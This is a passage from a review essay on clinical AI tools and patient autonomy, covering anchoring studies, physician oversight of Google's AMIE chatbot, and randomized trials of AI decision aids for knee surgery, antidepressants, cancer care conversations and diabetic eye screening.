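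A list of several options can therefore steer a doctor much as a single recommendation does. Showing more than one option does not prevent this if the list leaves out a good treatment, as the two-item list in the prostate cancer example left out surveillance.

Listing options to avoid had the most worrying effect. When the advice was poor, physicians chose the treatments it warned against 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent without the warning, even though these included good treatments. If the same thing happened with a ranked list like Watson's, labeling a treatment "not recommended" could keep a doctor from discussing it with the patient, even when the doctor was free to offer it.

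Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that future systems show the most direct advice first and let the doctor open further options if she wants them. That might suit a doctor who has to act within minutes. But if the patient has time to choose, she needs the further options even if she doesn't want them for her own decision, because she has to explain them to him. The display that best helps a doctor pick a treatment may not best prepare her to discuss several.

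### Scoring decisions that no patient made

No patient made a choice in any of the four main experiments. The dogs' X-rays came from past examinations, the internists and critical care physicians typed their answers into a survey, and the simulations with the journal cases used prepared clinicians' notes. None of the experiments varied whether the patient heard the AI's answer before or after a clinician checked it, so they don't show whether early review is better for patients than late review.

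The scores also came from experts, and for the reason Pozzi and colleagues give, expert scoring suits diagnoses better than treatments. In every sepsis case, the panel rated at least three treatments as somewhat likely to help, but a physician got credit only for choosing one with the top score. That may not matter much for fluids and vasopressors, since few patients have strong preferences about them and many are too ill to express any, but it would matter a great deal for prostate cancer. If a panel scored surgery highest because it controls the cancer best, a urologist who agreed on surveillance with a patient who feared incontinence would get no credit.

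The experiment would not detect the opposite failure. A doctor who always chose the panel's favorite treatment without telling anyone that alternatives existed would get a perfect score, even though she could be negligent under the rule in *McCulloch*.

Written cases may also exaggerate or hide effects that appear in real consultations. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomized studies of this kind have used fixed text, so the doctor does not have to decide what to ask. A real patient can interrupt, and may mention something that neither the doctor nor the AI had considered. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, physicians who had the results of a chatbot's preliminary consultation wrote notes that a classifier could barely distinguish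 from other physicians' notes. Their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that anchoring is weaker in real consultations than in written cases. But similar notes can follow very different conversations, and a note such as "discussed options, patient prefers surgery" does not record which options the patient heard about.

Another gap in the evidence is how clinicians' habits change as they use an AI. A physician who spends an hour with an unfamiliar AI may check it more carefully than one who has used it every day for a year and seldom seen it fail, or she may trust it less than she should once she knows it better. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people's decisions, most of them in medicine. Only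 51 examined how people's behavior changes with continued use. Wang and Baiocchi recommend starting and withdrawing the assistance at different times for different people, which would also show whether doctors get worse at working without it. If they do, a clinician-first rule would offer less protection over time, because the judgments doctors record before seeing the AI's would get worse.

In experiments like these, researchers could also ask each physician, after she chose a treatment, to list every alternative she would mention to the patient. They could then compare her list with the alternatives a panel considered reasonable. This would show whether doctors who judged first listed more reasonable alternatives than doctors who saw the AI's answer first, and whether seeing a single recommendation shortened the list even as it improved the choice of treatment. A doctor's survey answers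 do not always match what she tells a patient, but they would at least show which options she had in mind.

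## Supervised consultations: a physician checks what the AI tells the patient

In a supervised consultation, an AI talks to the patient and a physician checks its work. Google has tested two versions with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and works out possible diagnoses. In the first version, a physician must approve any diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient hears it. In the second, AMIE tells the patient which diagnoses are possible while a physician watches. Google tested them in separate studies, one with actors and one with real patients, so any comparison is rough.

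### How g-AMIE holds back its advice

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the first version, g-AMIE. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", because the system must not give individual medical advice during the interview. It may not name a diagnosis that could explain this patient's symptoms, or suggest a test, drug, referral or change of habits to suit them. A consultation has five steps:

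1. AMIE takes the patient's history by text chat. It starts with broad questions, forms a provisional list of diagnoses that the patient does not see, and asks more questions to tell them apart.
2. A second AI agent screens each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual medical advice, it revises the reply, making up to three attempts.
3. AMIE summarizes what it has learned, asks the patient to correct the summary, and invites questions. It explains that a physician will receive the conversation.
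4. The system drafts a medical note, which includes a ranked list of diagnoses and a plan, and then a message to the patient in plain language.
5. A physician reads the note and message next to the full transcript, on a screen called the clinician cockpit. She can edit any part of either. She then sends the message or, if the interview did not gather enough information, asks the patient for a follow-up consultation.

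This review is early and AI-first. The physician can do it whenever she has time, which is the main attraction for a busy clinic.

### What the overseeing physicians changed

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases. An actor played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a physician's supervision). Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had produced them, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

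| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Overseer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 20% | 17% |
| Raters agreed with the overseer's final decision | 50% | 40% | 28% |

The overseers asked for a follow-up consultation in only four of g-AMIE's 60 cases, but they often edited its drafts. In half the cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan. The raters judged that the edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in four cases and worsened it in 13. The edits tended to improve its follow-up recommendations but worsen its choice of tests. In 43 percent of cases, the raters thought the overseer had edited the message wrongly, either by changing what was fine or by leaving in something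 that needed changing.

In a fifth of the cases, raters scored the whole process as poor or very poor. On their scale, "poor" meant someone made a clinically significant error and the overseer failed to correct it or made the wrong decision about the message. A patient who knows a doctor approved the message would probably assume such failures are rare.

This may be partly because g-AMIE's drafts were better before review. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 82 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the physicians and 63 percent for the third group, so the overseers had fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce new ones. The overseers had no training in the task, and the raters may have had a different kind of clinic in mind when they judged what a good message should contain. Vedadi and colleagues also warn against reading the table as a ranking of the professions,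 since none of these clinicians normally interview patients by text without giving their opinions.

The scores also don't reflect some of what the overseers contributed. Overseers often added advice about when to seek more urgent care, and they consistently caught details that the interviewer had invented or recalled incorrectly. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Because the overseer had the transcript, she could see that the patient had reported this pain and move the diagnosis back up the list. With only the note, she would have had little reason to question the ranking.

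Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 percent less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Text consultations are a slow and unusual way of seeing patients, so this figure does not show how much time a clinic would save on ordinary visits. It also excludes the time a physician would spend answering patients who wrote back. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' cases, probably because its notes were longer. In interviews afterward, overseers said the editing was mentally demanding. They also wanted options beyond the two offered at the end, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

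### Several diagnoses, one plan

In one case, an actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain who had vomited twice in the past week. Near the end of the interview, g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything, and she mentioned that the vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding. When she asked whether her symptoms could be something serious, like cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review her case.

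The message the overseer approved explains four possible diagnoses: a peptic ulcer, inflammation of the stomach, inflammation of the esophagus and, less likely, stomach cancer. It then gives a single plan. The patient will need an urgent endoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the stomach with a camera on a flexible tube. She will start an acid-reducing drug twice a day, avoid certain foods and alcohol, and see a specialist. The overseer added that she should go to a hospital if the vomiting came back or she developed other warning signs.

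So the message leaves several diagnoses open but offers no choice about what to do. That may be reasonable, because the nurse practitioner or physician assistant who interviewed the same character also recommended an endoscopy, so there may have been no good alternative. But the message does not say that she can decline the endoscopy or what might happen if she did.

This is one of 60 messages, but g-AMIE's design makes a single plan likely. Its instructions for the message were to explain the possible diagnoses and outline the next steps, and they didn't mention comparing treatments. The note has headings for allergies, medications, past operations and social history, but none for what the patient hopes for or wants to avoid. The transcript might include these if the patient mentioned them, but g-AMIE had no specific instruction to ask.

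Suppose the man with localized prostate cancer used a system like this, and it drafted a message recommending surgery. Before he read it, his urologist could easily use the cockpit to add radiotherapy and surveillance and let him choose among the three, or she could edit the surgical plan and approve it. She would not know that he dreads incontinence unless he had brought it up himself.

The physician would also restore a missing option more easily if she could see which options the system had considered and dropped. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that records a probability for every option at each step, though they tested it only on past hospital records.

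### What actors can stand in for

Actors could present the same case to three interviewers, which allowed the results to be compared with a known answer. This is a good way to test whether g-AMIE withholds advice when a worried patient presses for it, and whether overseers catch errors. It would be hard to do with real patients because the same illness can't be repeated for each interviewer.

But an actor has no stake in the treatment. The character has a fear of surgery, or a job that makes hospital visits difficult, only if the writer of the case included it. The actors also filled in their questionnaires right after the interview, before an overseer had reviewed anything. They strongly preferred g-AMIE to the human interviewers on points such as empathy and listening, but they were rating a conversation that contained no diagnosis or plan. They never had the chance to question a plan,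 ask for another one or refuse it. The physicians who rated the messages considered whether the interviewer had respected the patient's autonomy, but only as one of many points within a broader score for building a relationship.

The system also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced. A newer model might write better drafts and miss fewer symptoms, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. Better drafts would not by themselves add a question about the patient's preferences, and they could make the overseers' edits look even less useful if the edits are judged only by whether they improve the diagnosis.

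### Real patients in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients had booked an urgent care visit and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. This version, which ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 models, ended the chat by telling patients which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, what next steps their doctor might want to discuss. It presented these as topics for the visit, not as conclusions.

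A physician watched each chat live through a shared screen, with her camera and microphone off. She was to interrupt if she saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Right after the chat, she spoke to the patient on the same video call to answer concerns and correct any mistakes. The clinician who would see the patient, not always their regular doctor, then received the transcript and a summary, including the possible diagnoses.

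Of the 114 patients who began the chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those also attended their visit. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They addressed patients three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

This is encouraging evidence of safety, but it has limits. The clinic had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those whose main complaint concerned mental health. Participants needed a computer and knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to test the system with odd questions. The study also had no comparison group.

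The lack of interruptions shows even less about patients' options, because the supervisors were not checking whether any were missing. AMIE's list left out the eventual diagnosis for 10 of the 98 patients, which is not surprising because AMIE could not examine patients or read their medical records. A supervisor had no reason to stop a chat over an incomplete list that posed no danger, so those patients depended on the clinician at the visit to consider diagnoses that were not on the list.

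It is somewhat unclear how freely the clinicians did so. Brodeur and colleagues took the eventual diagnosis from patients' charts eight weeks later. For 35 patients, that diagnosis was the conclusion of the clinician at the visit, with no test or specialist to confirm it, and many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list first. If the list anchored them, AMIE would look more accurate than it was. AMIE agreed somewhat more often with diagnoses that no test had confirmed, but the difference was not significant, and those cases may have been easier.

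### What patients and doctors thought of it

Most patients rated the conversation well, especially for politeness, listening and putting them at ease. Their attitudes toward AI became more positive after the chat and stayed that way after the visit. But fewer than half agreed that the chatbot was honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential. Trust was lower than in earlier AMIE studies with actors, perhaps because actors don't worry about where their medical details will end up.

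Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of these, they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit, so they had not seen the list of diagnoses that the AI had already given the patient and that they were supposed to discuss. Part of the cause was that AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it.

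Clinicians found the material helpful in 75 percent of the other 44 visits and somewhat harmful in one visit. They trusted the information in 64 percent of the visits, and in 57 percent they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The survey does not show whether the material led them to discuss more or fewer options with the patient.

In interviews, ten of the clinicians described patients who arrived better prepared, which left more time for discussion and, in their view, improved shared decision-making. This supports the hypothesis that hearing from an AI early can help a patient ask better questions, but the evidence is the impressions of the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients in the study. The supervisors were more cautious and warned that doctors and patients might rely on AMIE too much or become anchored on its diagnoses.

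Patients in the study rated how well AMIE had involved them in treatment decisions, but they did so right after the chat, before anyone had decided on a treatment. More than a fifth said they could not rate this or that it did not apply, and those who did rate it gave lower ratings than for most other questions. Brodeur and colleagues point out that AMIE had instructions to leave treatment decisions to the clinician. The survey after the visit, when such decisions had been made, covered whether the clinician seemed well informed and whether the visit was efficient, but not whether the patient had heard about alternatives or had a say.

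The researchers also had AMIE write a treatment plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. Physicians compared these with the clinicians' plans and judged the two similarly appropriate and safe, but the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. To blind the physicians, the researchers had another AI rewrite every plan as two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps. This was sensible, but the format left little room to show that a patient had been offered a choice. Like the g-AMIE simulation, the study did not record patients' preferences or check whether the plans fitted them.

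### Live supervision and delayed authorization compared

The two arrangements give patients different chances to take part:

| | Delayed authorization (g-AMIE) | Live supervision (Boston clinic) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's check of the diagnoses | Before the patient reads them | As the patient reads them, or just after |
| Correcting the history | During the interview | During the chat, in the talk afterward, and at the visit |
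| Asking about a diagnosis | Not during the interview; the study had no step for replies | During the chat, in the talk afterward, and at the visit |
| Refusing | The patient could ignore the plan, but the study did not test this | The patient could stop the chat, and could decline treatment at the visit |
| Physician's time | About 60% of a text consultation | The whole chat, in addition to the visit |

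For the Boston patients, review of the possible diagnoses came late but before any treatment, and a physician was there within minutes to discuss them. In the g-AMIE design, a physician reviews everything early, but the patient has the least opportunity to respond once there is something to respond to. Amy Zhang asked about cancer when the system could not answer, and she would have read the word "cancer" later in a message, with nobody there to ask.

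Her case also shows why waiting can be dangerous. The advice to go to a hospital if the vomiting returned came from the overseer, so she could not get it until the overseer had finished. If that took until the next morning, she would have spent the night without it. G-AMIE had told her only that the coffee-ground appearance could be a sign of something significant. As with the woman who had a stroke, a check meant to protect the patient could keep her from acting in time. A clinic could reduce this risk by letting the AI give standard emergency warnings at once and holding back only the diagnosis and plan.

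Live supervision avoids that delay but takes a lot of a physician's time. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan, whose chatbot, Mo, answers patients directly. A general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. A patient could still read a wrong answer, but would have little time to act on it before the physician reviewed it.

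Much of the advantage for the Boston patients came not from the live supervision but from the visit that followed, where someone could examine them, hear what they wanted and discuss treatment before it began. A g-AMIE patient would get something similar only if the overseer chose the follow-up consultation, which she was instructed to do when the interview had not gathered enough information. For a preference-sensitive decision, not knowing what the patient values should count as missing information. Before anyone booked an operation, the man with prostate cancer would then get an invitation to talk, or a message setting out his three options and asking which side effects worried him.

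## Trials that measured patients' decisions and use of care

Few studies of medical AI record what patients go on to choose. Some randomized trials did, or at least recorded whether patients came for care. They covered four conditions, and clinicians saw the AI's output at a different moment in each:

| Condition | What the AI produced | When a clinician saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis | The patient's chances of benefit and harm from surgery | At the same time as the patient, before they talked |
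| Depression | A ranking of antidepressants | With the patient, after both had entered information |
| Cancer | The risk of dying within 180 days | Before the visit; the software did not send it to the patient |
| Diabetic eye disease | A diagnosis from photographs of the retina | After the patient had heard it, if at all |

None of these trials randomized when clinicians reviewed the AI's recommendations. Each compared care with the AI to care without it, so differences in results between trials may be unrelated to the timing of review. A separate trial in Rwanda came closer to testing the effect of timing.

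### A forecast for patient and surgeon

People with advanced knee arthritis can exercise, lose weight, take painkillers, have injections or have the joint replaced. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, tested a program called Joint Insights on candidates for knee replacement at a clinic in Austin, Texas. They randomly assigned patients to two groups and analyzed data from 129. Both groups read material comparing the treatments. One group also answered questions about how much pain relief they wanted, whether they were ready for the recovery, and how much surgical risk they would accept, and then received a report estimating their own chances of improvement and complications after surgery.

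The surgeon and the patient received the report at the same time, and both could read it before the consultation. The surgeon then went through the figures with the patient. Nobody checked the forecast before the patient saw it, but the review took place during the same visit, before anyone had chosen a treatment.

The main outcome was decision quality. Patients answered five questions, including whether anyone had offered them a choice, how fully they had discussed surgery and its alternatives, and whether the surgeon had asked what they wanted. These answers reflect autonomy much more closely than an accuracy score would. Patients with the full program averaged 68.9 out of 100, compared with 48.8 for those who had only the educational material.

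*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial of the program at the same center, with 201 patients in the analysis. This trial added measures of decisional conflict (roughly, how unsure and ill-informed a patient feels about the choice) and of regret afterward.

| | Full program | Education only |
|---|---|---|
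| Decision quality (higher is better) | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Decisional conflict (lower is better) | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Regret at 3 months (lower is better) | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| Regret at 6–9 months | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Treatment matched the patient's preference | 91% | 76% |
| Had the knee replaced | 25% | 15% |

The differences in regret at three months and in surgery could be due to chance. The others were statistically significant.

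These are good results, but they don't show that the AI produced them. The full program added both the forecast and the questions about preferences, and the questions alone might have improved the conversation. There were also only two surgeons. Both knew which patients had used the full program, and one, Kevin Bozic, had helped develop it, though he had no personal financial interest in it.

Regret is also hard to interpret, because people tend to regret decisions that turn out badly. At six to nine months, the full-program group scored 69.5 out of 100 for knee health and the other group scored 47.0. That gap is larger than the 20-point improvement that Jayakumar and colleagues count as a substantial benefit for one patient. In the first trial, the program added only about five points. A report read before one appointment seems unlikely to have had such a large effect when most people in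 both groups did not have surgery. Greater engagement and sticking to treatment plans might explain some of the gap. Patients with better knees would probably have had fewer regrets however they had made the decision.

The program also gave patients personal percentages for surgery but only general information about the other treatments. Its developers had trained it on data from more than 700,000 people who had knee replacements, so it could forecast the results of surgery but not of exercise or weight loss.

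The full program might make surgery more attractive. In the first trial, 16 of 69 patients with the full program had a replacement, compared with 7 of 60 without it. In the second, 25 of 101 did, compared with 15 of 100. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the combined rates were 24 percent and 14 percent, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. Insurance could explain some of the gap, because more of the full-program group in the first trial had commercial coverage.

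More surgery would not necessarily mean less autonomy, because some patients may have learned that an operation they had feared was likely to help them. The higher proportion of patients whose treatment matched their preferences is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers measured those preferences after patients had seen the report, which may have influenced what they preferred.

Other programs of this kind have done less well. Jayakumar and colleagues describe a trial by Bansback and colleagues in which a personalized online aid, with a report for the surgeon, improved decision quality, mainly by increasing patients' knowledge. In further work on the same aid, the team found no clear benefit for regret, satisfaction or quality of life, and thought that patients and clinicians in a busy surgical clinic might not have had enough time to use it.

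### Letting preferences into the ranking

Antidepressants have different side effects, and people differ in which ones they will accept. PETRUSHKA, a web tool from the University of Oxford, collects these preferences before it ranks the drugs, as McDougall wanted value-flexible systems to do.

*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) explains how the software works. The clinician can first exclude drugs that are unsuitable because of the patient's medical history or other medication. The patient, usually on a separate device, can then choose which side effects he most wants to avoid, or give no preferences. For each drug, the software predicts how severe his depression will be after eight weeks, how likely he is to stop taking the drug, and how likely each side effect is. These predictions are based on trials with about 40,000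 participants and the health records of nearly 188,000 patients in England.

Relief of depression, staying on the drug and side effects each make up a third of the final score. The patient's answers determine only how the software divides the last third among the different side effects. Suppose two drugs score as follows, with invented numbers from 0 to 10:

| | Relieves depression | Patients stay on it | Avoids weight gain | Avoids sexual problems |
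|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Drug B | 6 | 7 | 9 | 4 |

For a patient concerned only about weight gain, drug A scores (8 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3, or 5.3, and drug B scores 7.3. For a patient concerned only about sexual problems, drug A scores 7.3 and drug B scores 5.7. The ranking reverses, as it should, because the two patients have different preferences.

A third patient would accept any side effect for the best chance of recovery. Drug A suits him better, but he can't enter that preference, because relief of depression counts for a third of the score whatever he answers. If the software split the side-effect third evenly, B would score slightly higher, 6.5 to 6.3. The software uses his values before it ranks the drugs, but only within limits that the designers set. Ostinelli and colleagues describe the equal weights as a choice for the first version, so they may change.

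The patient and clinician then look at the three highest-scoring drugs and the patient's chances of getting the side effects he cares about from each. The tool shows a drug's name only after they select it. This keeps a drug's reputation out of the comparison, but a patient whose sister did badly on one of the drugs cannot take that into account until he has selected it. To avoid overloading patients, the tool shows all 30 possible side effects only on the clinician's screen, so the clinician has to mention any that matter to the patient but that he did not think to choose.

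The trial also enrolled patients only after they and their clinicians had agreed to start an antidepressant, a bigger decision than which drug to take. The tool could improve the choice among drugs, but it did not cover psychotherapy or waiting, so a patient who had never heard of those options would not learn about them from it.

#### What happened to the patients

In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues report a trial at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned 540 people to a decision-support tool or to usual care. After eight weeks, 17 percent of the tool group had stopped taking the drug they were first prescribed, compared with 27 percent of the usual-care group. Side effects led 9 percent of the tool group and 16 percent of the usual-care group to stop.

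The evidence that the tool relieved depression is weaker. The groups' symptoms did not differ significantly at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the tool group scored about two points better on a 27-point questionnaire. But the researchers had scores for only 129 people in each group, fewer than half of those who started, and the patients knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026), assessors who did not know this found no significant difference in symptoms at either time.

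Staying on a drug is an imperfect sign of a good choice. Patients may continue because they don't know they could switch, and those who stop because they dislike the effects are using their right to refuse. Still, if more patients start on a drug that suits them, fewer should stop because of side effects.

Prescribing was also narrower in the usual-care group, where sertraline accounted for 52 percent of prescriptions. In the tool group, the three most common drugs were mirtazapine (29 percent), escitalopram (28 percent) and vortioxetine (24 percent). A clinician's habits may have determined which treatment many usual-care patients heard about, as with the surgeon in Rapid City, though sertraline could also have been a sensible first choice for many of them.

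The tool seemed to help patients in primary care but not those treated by psychiatrists. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) quotes Gregory Simon, who wrote an editorial on the trial, attributing this to psychiatrists' greater experience with a wide range of antidepressants. That is plausible, but the published figures show only 33 patients outside primary care, of whom eight stopped their drug, so the trial could hardly have detected a benefit in this group.

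It is also unclear which part of the tool helped patients. In an interview for HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani said the trial could not separate the effect of better matching patients to drugs from that of asking patients what they wanted. If the benefit came from asking, doctors could do much of that without software. The whole procedure takes about three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026), so lack of time would not be a good reason to skip it.

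The PReDicT trial offers a partial comparison with PETRUSHKA. *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* reports on 913 patients in a trial of an algorithm that used symptoms and behavioral tests to guide treatment. After eight weeks, depression had at least halved in 55.9 percent of patients whose treatment the algorithm guided and 51.8 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. PETRUSHKA did not improve symptoms at eight weeks either, and its success was on a different measure, so the two trials do not show that including preferences made PETRUSHKA succeed where prediction alone had failed.

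#### How typical these results are

Few AI decision aids have been through trials like these. Giorgetti and colleagues found six experimental studies, three of them published in 2024 or 2025. They excluded 70 studies in which an AI predicted risks or other scores, because those studies paid too little attention to what the predictions meant for shared decisions.

Di Palma and colleagues describe three other reviews with similar findings. One covered 39 publications on AI in collaborative care planning, but these varied too much to give an overall estimate of benefit. Another covered 26 studies of what people thought of AI decision aids. Patients often found them clear and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors, and too much or too little treatment. The third covered 67 studies of AI that measures or predicts patients' values, and few of the systems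 helped patients work out their own priorities.

The knee program and PETRUSHKA are therefore unusual in that both ask patients about their preferences and both have been tested in randomized trials. Their results are a reason to test other aids, but they do not show that an aid that infers preferences from a medical record would work as well.

### A prediction that prompts a conversation

An AI can also affect patients' decisions without recommending treatment. Many people with advanced cancer have no documented conversation with their doctors about what they want from the time they have left. One reason is that oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months, according to Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*.

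A trial at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics tested a way to prompt clinicians to talk with patients about their goals and priorities. Every Thursday, an algorithm used health records to estimate the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Clinicians received a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, excluding anyone below 10 percent. On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting the conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient. A weekly email also showed clinicians how their number of conversations compared with their colleagues'.

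All the clinics started with usual care and switched to the new system in random order over several months (a stepped-wedge trial). *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 20,506 patients after 40 weeks. The figures for care near death come from 1,188 patients who died, except the hospice figures, which come from 856.

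| | Usual care | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk visits that led to a recorded conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Entered hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The conversations became more common, even among patients the algorithm had not flagged. Among patients who died, the share who had had one rose from 20 to 31 percent. But clinicians recorded no conversation at about six in seven high-risk visits. Some may have had good reasons, such as planning to talk later, or may have held a conversation without using the right form. A patient whose oncologist ignored the text message would presumably never know that the software had suggested a conversation.

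The use of cancer drugs was the only measure of care near death that changed significantly, and the size of that change is uncertain. The raw percentages differ by about three points, but after adjusting for the clinic and the time of year, Manz and colleagues estimated that the odds of receiving these drugs had fallen by three-quarters. Only 96 patients received them in their last two weeks of life, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. The reduction was not statistically significant among the patients the algorithm had rated as high-risk, who should have benefited most.

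Manz and colleagues regard less of this treatment as better care, but it serves patients' autonomy only if they wanted less. One patient may stop chemotherapy because a conversation made clear that she would rather spend her last weeks at home. Another may stop because her oncologist, having seen a high risk of death, no longer presents chemotherapy as worth trying. Both would count as improvements in the trial. Manz and colleagues did not ask patients about their experience, so they cannot distinguish between these cases.

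The timing is promising, though, because the prediction prompted the clinician to ask about values before the next treatment decision, and the AI had not ranked any options that could anchor the clinician or the patient. Errors also did less harm than they would in a treatment recommendation. About 35 percent of the patients rated as high-risk died during the study, so most were still alive at the end. A conversation about their priorities might have upset some of them, but it did not take away any treatment.

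The method uses both a prediction and prompts, and Manz and colleagues could not separate their effects. In a later trial with 4,450 patients, researchers sent prompts to clinicians, patients, both or neither. According to *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, prompting both produced a marginal improvement in recorded conversations over an active control. Prompting patients directly has the advantage that the question reaches them even if their clinician is too busy to raise it.

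### Eye screening with no clinician in between

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Young people with diabetes should have regular eye exams, but many don't, partly because an exam requires an extra appointment and trip. The ACCESS trial tested an AI that diagnoses this damage from photographs of the retina, which a camera operator takes during an ordinary diabetes visit. Patients get the result immediately, without a clinician checking it first.

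In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an autonomous AI exam for diabetic retinopathy or a referral to an eye specialist along with an explanation of why the exam mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22 percent) in the referral group within six months.

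The AI reported disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64 percent) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22 percent of the referral group. But the 25 people had just heard that they had an eye disease, which is a stronger reason to make an appointment than hearing only that an exam is due, regardless of who delivers the news.

Offering the exam at the clinic probably did more to help these patients complete it than dropping early clinician review did. The referral group could still have a specialist's exam, but one that requires a day off school and a long drive is harder to get than one down the corridor. A clinic could also take photographs during the visit and send them to a specialist, and everyone would still complete the exam, though ACCESS did not test that arrangement. Patients waiting for the specialist would lose the immediate result and perhaps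 some of the urgency that comes with it.

Clinician review would protect these young people from false alarms. A retina specialist who later reviewed the images found that the AI had missed no cases of diabetic eye disease and had correctly cleared 78.9 percent of the people without it. The AI gave positive results to 25 of the 81 people, so these figures imply that only about ten had the disease and about 15 were wrongly told they had it.

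A false alarm here led to an eye appointment, where a specialist could correct the error before any treatment. This review comes late, but it leaves the patient's medical options open. It protects only patients who attend the appointment, and nine of the 25 had not done so after six months. Any of the nine who had no disease may have gone on worrying about it, while those who did have it were not getting care, even though the AI's result had been correct and fast.

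In a survey, 85 percent of the AI group said they would be likely to choose an AI exam next time, and 57 percent said the same of an exam by an eye specialist, so some were open to either. Some participants already knew the system from an earlier study, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

### Hearing the result now or after a human check

The Rwandan trial by Mathenge and colleagues addressed the question that ACCESS left open. An AI graded every participant's eye photographs, and the researchers then randomized only the patients whose results called for a referral (*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*). One group heard the AI's result immediately, and the other heard it later.

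*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI in diabetic eye disease, describes a trial in which 275 of the 827 people screened needed a referral. One group was told immediately, and the other was told after a human had graded the images. In the first group, 51.5 percent went to the referral clinic, compared with 39.6 percent in the second, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Patients who were told immediately also went sooner.

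This trial comes closest to a randomized comparison of early and late review. It suggests that checking a result before the patient hears it can reduce the number who get care, even when the wait is short (three to five days, according to Wolf and colleagues). Because the human check and the delay came together, the trial cannot show what would happen if a human graded the images within minutes. It also measured whether patients attended, not whether they understood the result or felt free to decline.

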